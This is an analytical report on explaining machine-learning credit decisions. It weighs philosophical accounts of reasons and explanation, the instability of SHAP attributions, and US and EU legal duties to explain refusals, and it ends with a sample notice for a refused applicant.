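Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that discloses a model's entire computation. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch it process the 100,000 or so integers that represent her. She points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the network and asks what it means for her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She then asks whether she was rejected because of her income,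 her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, and the bank can only point to the calculation again.

Everything the bank showed Lucie was correct, but she could not use it. Somebody has to decide what to leave out of any shorter version, as researchers do when they describe a circuit, and people may choose differently. A defender of the causal view can reply that the process still rules out some of the shorter versions.

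*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of its features, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that does not. She thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. If so, "because he is black" would be a false account of how COMPAS produced a man's score, even if the linear model predicted that score accurately.

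On the causal view, two correct descriptions of one calculation can differ in detail but cannot contradict each other. Either one of Alice's lists is wrong about the calculation, or SHAP is the wrong tool for describing it. The second seems more likely, because Kernel SHAP with 100 background records runs the model more than 100,000 times, almost always on artificial records, whereas Alice's refusal came from a single run on her own record.

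### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. This distinction helps us decide whether the causal view tells us which of the two letters is right. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has low savings and a bad credit history, and believes that either is a good ground for refusing her. He has two reasons to refuse her, but he may have done so only because of the savings.

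Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action. According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, Davidson's main argument is that there is no real alternative to this view. A list of considerations that made the refusal reasonable would include both marks, so we could not tell from it which one the officer acted on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents the causal theory as his answer to the fact that we have many reasons for what we do but act on only one.

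Computer programs can work in the same way. Rudin presents a model with three ordered rules as an alternative to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and then for anyone with more than three. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets both the first rule and the last. A program that applies the rules in order stops after checking his age and sex and never checks his offences, although they would have been enough for the same prediction. If a programmer moved the last rule to the top, every prediction would stay the same, but the program would stop after checking his offences.

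Which reason was operative can therefore depend on the program's steps. A mathematical function has no steps, because it only pairs inputs with outputs. For the lender, let s be 1 if savings are low and c be 1 if the credit history is bad, with 0 otherwise. The following formulas all give 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and they agree about every applicant:

- s + (1 − s) × c
- c + (1 − c) × s
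- the smaller of 1 and s + c

For an applicant with both marks, a computer using the top formula multiplies her credit history by zero, so only her savings contribute to the result. With the middle formula, it multiplies her savings by zero instead. The bottom formula treats the marks equally, adding them to get 2 and then cutting the total to 1. Asking which mark decided the result then makes no more sense than asking which of two people opened a door when they pushed together and either could have opened it alone.

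Neural networks usually resemble the bottom formula, since they combine many inputs in weighted sums. There may often be no fact about which of several sufficient reasons produced a network's decision. Where there is such a fact, a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot find it, because all three programs give the same output for every possible record. This rules out Kernel SHAP, and also a list of sufficient reasons, which would be the same for all three.

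For Davidson, a reason consists of a belief and an attitude, such as wanting something, and these have to cause the action in the right way. Speaks quotes Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could get rid of it by loosening his hold. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but they were not his reason for letting go.

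A computer could have a similar fault. Suppose that when an applicant's savings balance is zero, a program misreads the next entry, her income, as zero too, and the model refuses her because of the income. Her savings caused the refusal, but only through this error. A causal account has to exclude cases like this, and Speaks notes how difficult it is to say what "the right way" is.

### What would have changed the decision

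An explanation could instead identify what made a difference to the outcome. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, connect this idea with philosophers such as David Lewis and James Woodward, who worked on counterfactual theories of causation. In machine learning it has led to counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar record that would have received a different result. One method, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, searches for the record c that solves

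arg min_c max_λ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where x is the real record, f is the model, T is the desired output and d measures the distance between two records. The term with λ penalises any record that misses the desired output, so the search looks for the closest record that reaches it.

In the earlier linear model, the risk is 0.10, plus 0.01 for each month of the loan and 0.05 for each missed payment. An applicant with a 72-month loan and two missed payments has a risk of 0.92. If the lender accepts anyone with a risk of 0.50 or below, at least three changes would have got her the loan. The table shows how far each change is from her real record, which depends on how many months of loan length one missed payment counts as.

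| Record that would succeed | Distance if a missed payment counts as 1 month | Distance if it counts as 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months, two missed payments | 42 | 42 |
| 35 months, one missed payment | 38 | 49 |
| 40 months, no missed payments | 34 | 56 |

The last record is the closest if a missed payment counts as one month, and the first is the closest if it counts as twelve. A lender who changed the distance measure would give her a different explanation, but both would be true. Anyone with access to the model could check both explanations by running the model on the altered records. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this exactness as an advantage over methods that approximate the model.

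They worry more about relevance, since a true counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. This applicant can ask for a shorter loan but cannot undo a missed payment. Rudin objects that which change is smallest may vary from person to person, and that judging this can require information outside the database. The lender could partly meet this objection by offering several changes and letting the applicant choose.

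A deeper difficulty arises when the grounds for a decision are redundant. If either mark is enough for a refusal, neither made a difference by itself, so both letters seem to be wrong, yet the two marks were plainly responsible. One reply is that they made the difference together, because fixing both would have got her the loan. Another is to consider each mark with the other removed. If her credit history had been good, her savings alone would have led to the refusal. The applicant needs the first reply if she wants to know what to fix, while the second explains why it is still natural to call her savings a reason.

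Alice's lists contain scores but no changes to the features, so we can't judge them by difference-making as they stand. We could test each list by setting its three features to the values of a typical accepted applicant and checking whether the refusal is reversed. Both lists might pass this test, or neither.

### An answer to somebody's question

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued in 1990 that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. They also summarise Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes selected from many, and treat explaining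 as part of a conversation.

The second lender refuses only people who have both low savings and a bad credit history. An applicant with both asks why she was refused when her brother, whose savings are just as low, got a loan. The answer is her credit history. She then asks why the lender accepted her last year, when her credit history was just as bad. The answer is that her savings have fallen since. The two answers involve different features, but both correctly explain the same refusal.

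This does not work with the lender who rejects anyone with either mark. Everyone that lender accepts has neither, so they all differ from her in both respects. If the lender's letter mentions only one mark, the lender has chosen between them when her question did not require a choice.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) go further and make explanation depend on what the listener knows and wants. A car may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because somebody painted it red, because red is its owner's favourite colour, or because the dealer had no other colours left. A physics teacher and a friend of the owner would want different reasons. Similarly, telling a customer that the algorithm's output was "no" may give a reason why she was refused, but it does not explain the refusal, because it gives her no insight into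 how the decision came about. They contrast their view with Robert Nozick's, on which one truth explains another whether or not anybody knows it.

The worry is that a comforting falsehood might then count as an explanation. Besold and Uckelman require an explanation to be relevant to the question, to help the listener act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true. In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, Kasirzadeh (2019) takes the stricter view that explanations must be true. Nora, the job applicant in her example, wants more than a story that makes sense of her rejection. Kasirzadeh treats the audience's assumptions separately, as affecting how people interpret explanations.

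Nora's question can still have several answers. Kasirzadeh breaks it into five, which ask:

- which of her features caused the rejection;
- which were correlated with it;
- which statistical assumptions and optimisation goals contributed;
- what role the training data played;
- which of her measurable characteristics the decision used.

If the company trained the model to find people who will stay a long time, that goal and her short stay in her last job both help explain her rejection. Kasirzadeh also argues that some of these explanations are mathematical and not causal. For instance, the lender's rule itself guarantees a refusal for anyone with low savings, whatever steps the computer takes.

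Kasirzadeh's version seems easier to defend, because the facts determine the answer once the audience has chosen the question. Under it, different contrasts justify different answers, but the same question should not get two incompatible answers. Alice's lists are incompatible in this way if both compare her with the same group of people. If she asks only for a reason, however, either list might supply a true answer, and people routinely accept being given one reason out of several.

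### A simplified model of the model

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simple one, much as scientists do with physical systems. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering, but GPS satellites also need corrections from general relativity. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful, and Mary Hesse's division of a scientific model's properties into those known to match the real system, those known not to match it, and those whose status is unknown. To rely on a simplified explanation, people need to know where it is accurate, where it is inaccurate, and where nobody has checked.

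An invented model from earlier in this report assigns a risk of 0.09 to someone with no missed payments, adds 0.30 for each of the first three missed payments, and stays at 0.99 after that. The table shows three straight lines that approximate it.

| Line | Missed payments covered | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09, plus 0.30 for each payment | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| 0.99 throughout | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| Best-fitting single line (least squares) | 0 to 5 | 0.21 |

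The first line implies that another missed payment adds 0.30 to the risk, and the second that it adds nothing. They contradict each other as descriptions of the whole model, but each is exact within its range. The third covers every applicant but is inaccurate, and gives someone with five missed payments an impossible probability of 1.16. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, its accuracy and the number of cases it covers.

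Choosing the range is harder with more features. With 16 features, a linear approximation has only 17 adjustable numbers to fit tens of thousands of combinations of known and missing features. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that LIME gives more weight to combinations close to the real record, DeepLIFT fits only the closest ones, and SHAP averages over all of them. They see no general reason to call any of these choices the best.

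Rudin thinks explanations that approximate a model must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, we would not need the original model. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the person receiving it cannot tell whether her case is one of them. Rudin would call these approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

This argument assumes that an explanation is a second model meant to replace the first. But a statement like "this lender refuses everyone with low savings" can be completely accurate without covering any other applicants. An error rate of 10% is also less worrying if we know where the errors are. Still, Rudin's complaint is a fair criticism of much current practice, since Mittelstadt and colleagues also find that researchers generally avoid testing their approximations or working out where they apply.

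Alice's lists fail as simplified models because they don't include a margin of error. Over applicant 187's five runs, the scores for savings and the checking account covered almost the same range, so someone who reported the ranges would have no basis for ranking either feature above the other. If the lists gave ranges, two runs could produce slightly different scores without anyone having to choose between the runs.

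### Whether the decision was warranted

Rudin describes a neural network that analysed X-rays and had learned to pick up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. The presence of that word might correctly explain one of the network's diagnoses, but it would not justify believing the diagnosis. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a similar distinction by Biran and McKeown between an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at a prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct.

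A prediction can also be unwarranted because the record is wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries contain typing errors, more than half of the forms will have at least one error. (With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.) Even if an attribution method described exactly how the model used a mistyped number, the person would still have good grounds to contest the result.

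Attribution scores do not show whether a refusal was warranted. Suppose a lender would lose 5,000 if Alice defaulted and earn 1,000 if she repaid. If her predicted default probability of 0.94 is well calibrated, the lender can expect to lose an average of 0.94 × 5,000 − 0.06 × 1,000 = 4,640 on each loan like hers. The lender therefore has a financial reason to refuse her whether or not either of her attribution lists is right. Refusing her may still be wrong if the model relies on something that lenders ought not to use, and then it matters a great deal which features produced the prediction.

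Justification is arguably a separate subject from explanation, because whether a decision was acceptable depends on the accuracy of the record and on ethical standards as well as on how the model reached its output. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that everyday explanations often work as arguments. People who ask for an explanation may want to know whether they should accept the decision, and an answer that gives them no way to challenge it will not help.

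They also warn that an organisation could offer a rational-sounding ground for a decision it could not otherwise justify, to discourage people from contesting it. Davidson's distinction matters here because a bad credit history might justify a refusal that the lender based on something else. The applicant therefore needs to know both what produced the decision and whether that was a good ground for it.

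The two letters do not conflict as justifications if low savings and a bad credit history are both acceptable grounds. If only one is acceptable, the applicant will also want to know whether the lender would have refused her on that ground alone.

### Doubts about explaining opaque models

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, deny that a complicated model generally has a "true internal reason" for a decision. They argue that there is no mathematically unique way to measure how much each feature contributed, so every attribution method relies on its own assumptions. They illustrated this by applying four methods to a single person in the Adult dataset and a single model built from decision trees. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave its largest score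 to the ninth.

A decision can have true reasons even if there is no unique measure of them. One city can be larger than another by population and smaller by area, but each still has a definite population and a definite area. Similarly, a model's decision has exact Shapley values for a given estimand, a definite set of changes that would reverse it, and one complete reason. Bordt and colleagues have a good case that no single reason is preferred over all the others, but it does not show that there are no reasons to find, which is the strongest conclusion people might draw from unstable explanations.

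They also point out that a model can use only the features in its data. A medical model might predict a disease from a patient's age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. This limits what we can learn about the patient from an explanation of the model. But age may still be the reason for the model's output, even though it doesn't cause the disease.

Their practical argument depends on who chooses the explanation. Researchers who are debugging a model want the most informative method. But a bank and a customer who wants to contest a refusal have opposing interests, and the bank usually provides the explanation. If several methods are defensible, the bank can choose the one whose result is hardest to challenge without saying anything false. This would remain a problem even if every method were exact and perfectly repeatable. Bove and colleagues agree that explaining a model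 after the fact is underdetermined, and note that a developer could exploit disagreements between methods to rationalise unfair decisions.

Rudin proposes replacing opaque models in high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand directly. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model had similar error rates to COMPAS. She reports that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model, although building an understandable one can take considerable computing and expertise. She bases this claim on her own projects and is most confident about it for structured data with meaningful features, which is the kind lenders use.

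A transparent model would end most disputes about what the model does, but some decisions would still have more than one reason. The 19-year-old with five prior offences meets two of the three rules, so somebody could tell him about only one. Because the model is transparent, he could find the other by reading the rules himself.

### Can a model without beliefs have reasons?

Lucie wanted to know which considerations led SmartCredit to give her a low score. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a system like this has contentful reasons, meaning internal states that are about something such as her income, or only performs a very complicated calculation. The question is pressing under Davidson's theory, which defines reasons in terms of beliefs and attitudes. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, rejects Davidson's account partly because it obscures the role of an agent's own reasons. It is unclear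 whether a credit model has any reasons of its own.

Cappelen and Dever invent a sceptic called Alfred, who builds AI systems. He thinks the 550 is the result of millions of calculations by reliable software and means nothing in itself. When the bank says that Lucie is a high risk, he thinks the meaning comes from the people involved. A philosopher replies with the example of SkinVision, a program that assesses moles. Suppose its programmer had made it print "guilty of second degree murder" where it now prints a high chance of malignancy. If the meaning of its output came from the programmer's labels, it would apparently have become legal software. Alfred denies this, because the program's training made it a detector of medical conditions. But this suggests that its outputs have a meaning that does not depend on the labels.

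Cappelen and Dever develop a theory of this kind, in which the content of a system's states depends partly on factors outside the system, such as its causal history. They do not claim to have refuted Alfred, and they leave open how much content a particular system has.

If Alfred is right, "SmartCredit considered Lucie's income too low" is only a loose way of speaking. But whether a higher number in the income field would have changed her score does not depend on whether any state of the network is about income. The lack of content would therefore rule out reasons in Davidson's sense, but it would not affect the causal and counterfactual accounts.

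Unstable explanations do not help Alfred's case. Rerunning SHAP changes the feature rankings but not the model's training or how the bank uses it, so any content that depends on that training or use stays the same.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies the five accounts to the two letters, for the lender who treats either mark as enough, and to Alice's lists.

| What an explanation should track | One letter names savings, the other credit history | Two SHAP runs give Alice top-3 lists with nothing in common |
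|---|---|---|
| The process that produced the output | Both are true but partial if both marks contributed; only one is true if the program used only one mark | At least one list misdescribes the process, or SHAP is the wrong tool |
| What would have changed the decision | Neither mark made a difference alone; the two together did | No verdict until somebody tests changes to the listed features |
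| The answer to a particular question | Both are true as partial answers; neither is true as the only or main reason | Both can be right if they compare her with different groups; at most one can be right if the comparison is the same |
| A simplified model of the system | Both are accurate if they mean that the lender refuses everyone with that mark | Neither is adequate without a margin of error |
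| Whether the decision was warranted | No conflict if both are acceptable grounds | Neither list settles the matter |

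## What should a person affected by the decision be told?

The law already settles part of what an explanation should describe. An American lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a European company that automates a decision must explain the procedure it actually applied. For an applicant like 187, a single SHAP run could satisfy the American rule only by luck and would not satisfy the European one.

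### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. According to a passage of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bankers, the lender cannot just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

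The commentary describes two methods that lenders may use to select the reasons when a scoring system gives points for each factor. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. The commentary does not expressly forbid methods that fail this test, but a lender who used one would have no assurance that it was acceptable.

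The two approved methods can themselves disagree, as an invented scorecard shows.

| | Savings | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 15 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 22 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 32 |
| Shortfall from those who only just passed | 12 | 15 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 20 | 17 |

The first method gives her credit history as the main reason for the decision, and the second gives her savings. Apart from the sign, these shortfalls are exact marginal Shapley values, because the scorecard adds up points. The two methods differ only in their background data. The CFPB has in effect approved two estimands and left the choice to the lender.

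A neural network doesn't give separate points for savings, so the lender needs a substitute for those points. SHAP with one of the two approved comparison groups is a natural candidate if the lender computes the scores accurately enough. All sixteen German Credit features go into the model, so any top-3 list contains only factors that the system scored. But if the principal reasons are the three largest scores for one comparison group, at least one of Alice's two lists omits some of them. Changing the order within a list would do less harm, since under the commentary lenders must identify the principal reasons but need not rank them.

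The CFPB applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not avoid giving specific reasons by saying their model was too complex to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against choosing the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the actual reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in a notice quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, because the circulars interpreted the regulation and did not create that duty.

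### The procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people in the European Union ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

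The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the actual assessment differed from the one she had been shown, the company had to explain the difference. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, so the bank that showed Lucie its entire network would have failed too. The company could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. CK had to be able to understand which of her data it had used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

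A top-3 list from one SHAP run does not describe a procedure, and it leaves out most of the data the model used. The Court suggested a more promising approach when it said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that Shapley values can be a poor guide to the effects of such changes. A lender can find these effects by running the model on altered records, and if the model is fixed, the results will be the same every time.

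CK also wanted to check whether what she was told was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. The CJEU ruled that if a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A court that received the model this way could rerun the explanation and discover that it was unstable, which an applicant who has only a single letter cannot do.

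### Article 86 and its starting date

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

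Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The right CK relied on concerns fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the final decision after seeing a model's output.

The lender could explain the system's role in applicant 187's case without an attribution, by stating that the model returned a probability of 0.94 and describing how its staff use that number. If the "main elements" include the leading features, one unstable run could omit some of them, as it could under Regulation B. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A list of features that changes between runs would be a poor basis for a challenge.

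It is less clear when the right begins. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's classification rules and main requirements for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date did not change, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

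But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant refused credit in October 2026 therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86, although the wording could be read otherwise. Even after December 2027, a lender may be exempt, because the amended Act excludes the operators of most systems already in use by then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards.

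### Ways of reporting an unstable explanation

A lender whose explanations vary has several alternatives to reporting one run.

| Method | What applicant 187 could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stable core | No feature qualifies | Five runs |
| Interval for each score | Six features raised the risk, but their ranges overlap | More runs |
| Agreement among good models | Only what holds for every model compared | Finding and explaining the other models |
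| Certified stability | Whether a set of features keeps its result as others are added | Modifying the model and running it many more times |
| Referral to a person | The reviewer's reasons, if the reviewer makes the decision | Staff time |
| A simple model | Exact reasons for that model's decision | Building and testing a replacement |

The median German Credit applicant has three features in their stable core (those in the top three in at least four of five runs), so this method would often give a usable answer. But the core can change from one set of five runs to the next. A feature with an 80% chance of reaching the top three in each run qualifies in 74% of sets, and one with a 50% chance qualifies in 19%. A lender who adopts this method should use more than five runs for anyone who contests a decision.

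The range from the lowest to the highest of the five scores shows how much a feature's score varies. If the runs are independent, this range contains the median of all the scores the feature could get about 94% of the time, because the chance that all five fall on the same side of the median is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. With sixteen features, this does not guarantee that all the ranges contain their medians at once. Ten runs would lower the chance of a miss to one in 512 per feature, and all sixteen ranges would then contain their medians with a probability of at least 31/32, or about 97%.

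These intervals reflect only chance variation between runs, so k-means backgrounds would give narrow intervals even where the scores are far from the full-data result. Overlapping intervals also do not prove that two features changed places, because both scores may rise and fall together. To check the order, the lender has to compare the two features within each run.

Laberge and colleagues, in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023), handle differences between models by considering all the models of a given type that fit the data about equally well and keeping only the statements that are true of every one. Savings rank above age if every model gives savings a larger score, but if the models differ on which score is larger, the two features stay unranked. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs of features undecided. Laberge and colleagues applied the method to additive models,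 kernel ridge regression and random forests, for which they could work out what all the well-fitting models had in common. Doing the same for large neural networks would be harder.

Unlike averaging the models' scores, this method keeps only statements that are true of the lender's own model, provided that model is among those compared. But it can also discard true statements. Suppose model A refuses people for missed payments and model B refuses them for overdrafts. Neither feature outranks the other in both models, so a lender who uses A could not tell applicants that missed payments produced the refusal. The method is therefore better suited to a scientist who wants conclusions about the data than to an applicant who wants to know about one model.

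The same idea works for reruns of a single model. For applicant 187, existing credits scored above savings in one run and below savings in at least three, so the lender would not rank the two. But it could report that each of the six leading features raised the estimated risk in every run.

"Certified stability" may refer to the model's classification rather than the ranking of features. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), Xue, Alur and Wong start with a set of features chosen by an attribution method. They guarantee that the model's classification from those features alone will stay the same if up to a certain number of the others are added back. To obtain the guarantee, they smooth the model by averaging its outputs over many copies of the input with random features hidden. A lender would have to use the smoothed model for the decision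 too, or the guarantee would not apply to the model that refused the applicant. Goldwasser and Hooker's test is more relevant to the ranking itself.

A lender could also withhold an unstable attribution and refer the case to a person. Low agreement between models on Thackshanaramana's score could trigger the referral. Under Regulation B, if the scoring system has already refused the applicant, the reasons must come from that system, even if an employee writes the letter. If the system passes the case to an employee who then refuses it, the reasons must relate to what the employee reviewed. If the score alone leaves the case undecided and a person then refuses it, the notice must draw on both the score and the person's review. Referral can therefore produce a new decision with its own reasons, but it cannot supply better reasons for a decision the model has already made. The reviewer may also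 misreport their own reasons.

Rudin proposes replacing the model with one that people can read. On a scorecard, the CFPB's methods give exact shortfalls without sampling, although the choice of comparison group can still change their order. Replacing the model would help future applicants, but it would not explain why the neural network refused applicant 187, because the new model might refuse the same person for different reasons or not refuse them at all.

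### Does averaging answer a question nobody asked?

If five runs give five different lists, averaging them will produce one stable list, but it may not explain what anyone wanted to know. Whether it does depends on what the lender averages.

Averaging the scores from random background samples is easy to defend when the model and the definition of v stay fixed. As the invented example with four background applicants showed, the average over all possible samples equals the result for the full comparison group. How an applicant differs from applicants in general is a definite question, and the second of the CFPB's methods is a way to answer it for scorecards. The applicant may care more about how she differs from people who only just got a loan. Averaging over samples of general applicants won't tell her that, so the lender has to choose the comparison group before computing the scores.

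Averaging ranks is riskier. Suppose four runs give the amount of credit a score of 0.030 and savings a score of 0.029, and a fifth run gives them 0.018 and 0.065. The amount of credit has the better average rank, but its average score is 0.028, compared with 0.036 for savings. Someone who wants to estimate which feature has the larger Shapley value should average the scores.

The objection fully applies to averaging different attribution methods. In the earlier linear model, the applicant's loan length had a SHAP score of 0.48 and a gradient of 0.01 per month. Their average is 0.245, but it does not measure anything, because the first number is a difference in probability and the second is a rate of change. An average across models, such as models A and B, can at least describe the training procedure.

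### A notice for applicant 187

A lender who had only the five published runs could write:

> We refused your application because our model estimated a 94% probability that you would be a bad credit risk. We compared your record with samples of other applicants' records five times. The factors that most often ranked among the top three were your savings, your checking account, your credit history and the amount you asked to borrow. Each raised the estimate in all five comparisons, but their order changed, so we cannot tell you which mattered most.

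This notice lists four factors because each ranked in the top three in three of the five runs, while no other feature did so more than twice. Four is also the most reasons that the CFPB considers useful. A notice based on a single run could have listed existing credits as a main reason.

Five runs are still weak grounds for choosing these four features. More computation would take only minutes, so the lender should do it before sending the notice and correct the list if the leading features change. If many features remain nearly tied, a list of four may have to omit some that mattered about as much, and the lender should say so in the notice.

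To meet the European standard, the lender would also have to explain how the model used the applicant's data. It could test whether a smaller or shorter loan would have been approved and include the result in the notice. This would also be more useful to the applicant, because the notice so far doesn't show what they would have to change. The ranges and ranks from each run belong in the file, where a court or auditor can check them.

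### How people respond to conflicting explanations

A notice that admits uncertainty may be accurate but still confuse its reader. The best-known experiments were on people who use a model's advice, not people affected by its decisions.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can therefore work as an argument for the model's answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested a remedy in which people identifying deceptive reviews with a model's help also saw an explanation for the opposite verdict. They relied less on the model when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

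This result supports showing disagreement to a loan officer who has yet to decide. But the dissenting explanations were for a different prediction, whereas applicant 187's five lists all explain the same refusal. A second list might make a reviewer doubt the model, or might convince them that there were more grounds to refuse. When lists conflict, people can also choose the one they like, as some of Krishna and colleagues' participants did.

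Refused applicants have a different task, which is to decide whether to contest the result, correct their record or apply for another loan. A useful experiment would give each person in that position one ranked list of reasons, an unranked group of reasons, or a change that would have reversed the decision. The researchers would then ask what the person would do next and run the model to see whether that plan would work.
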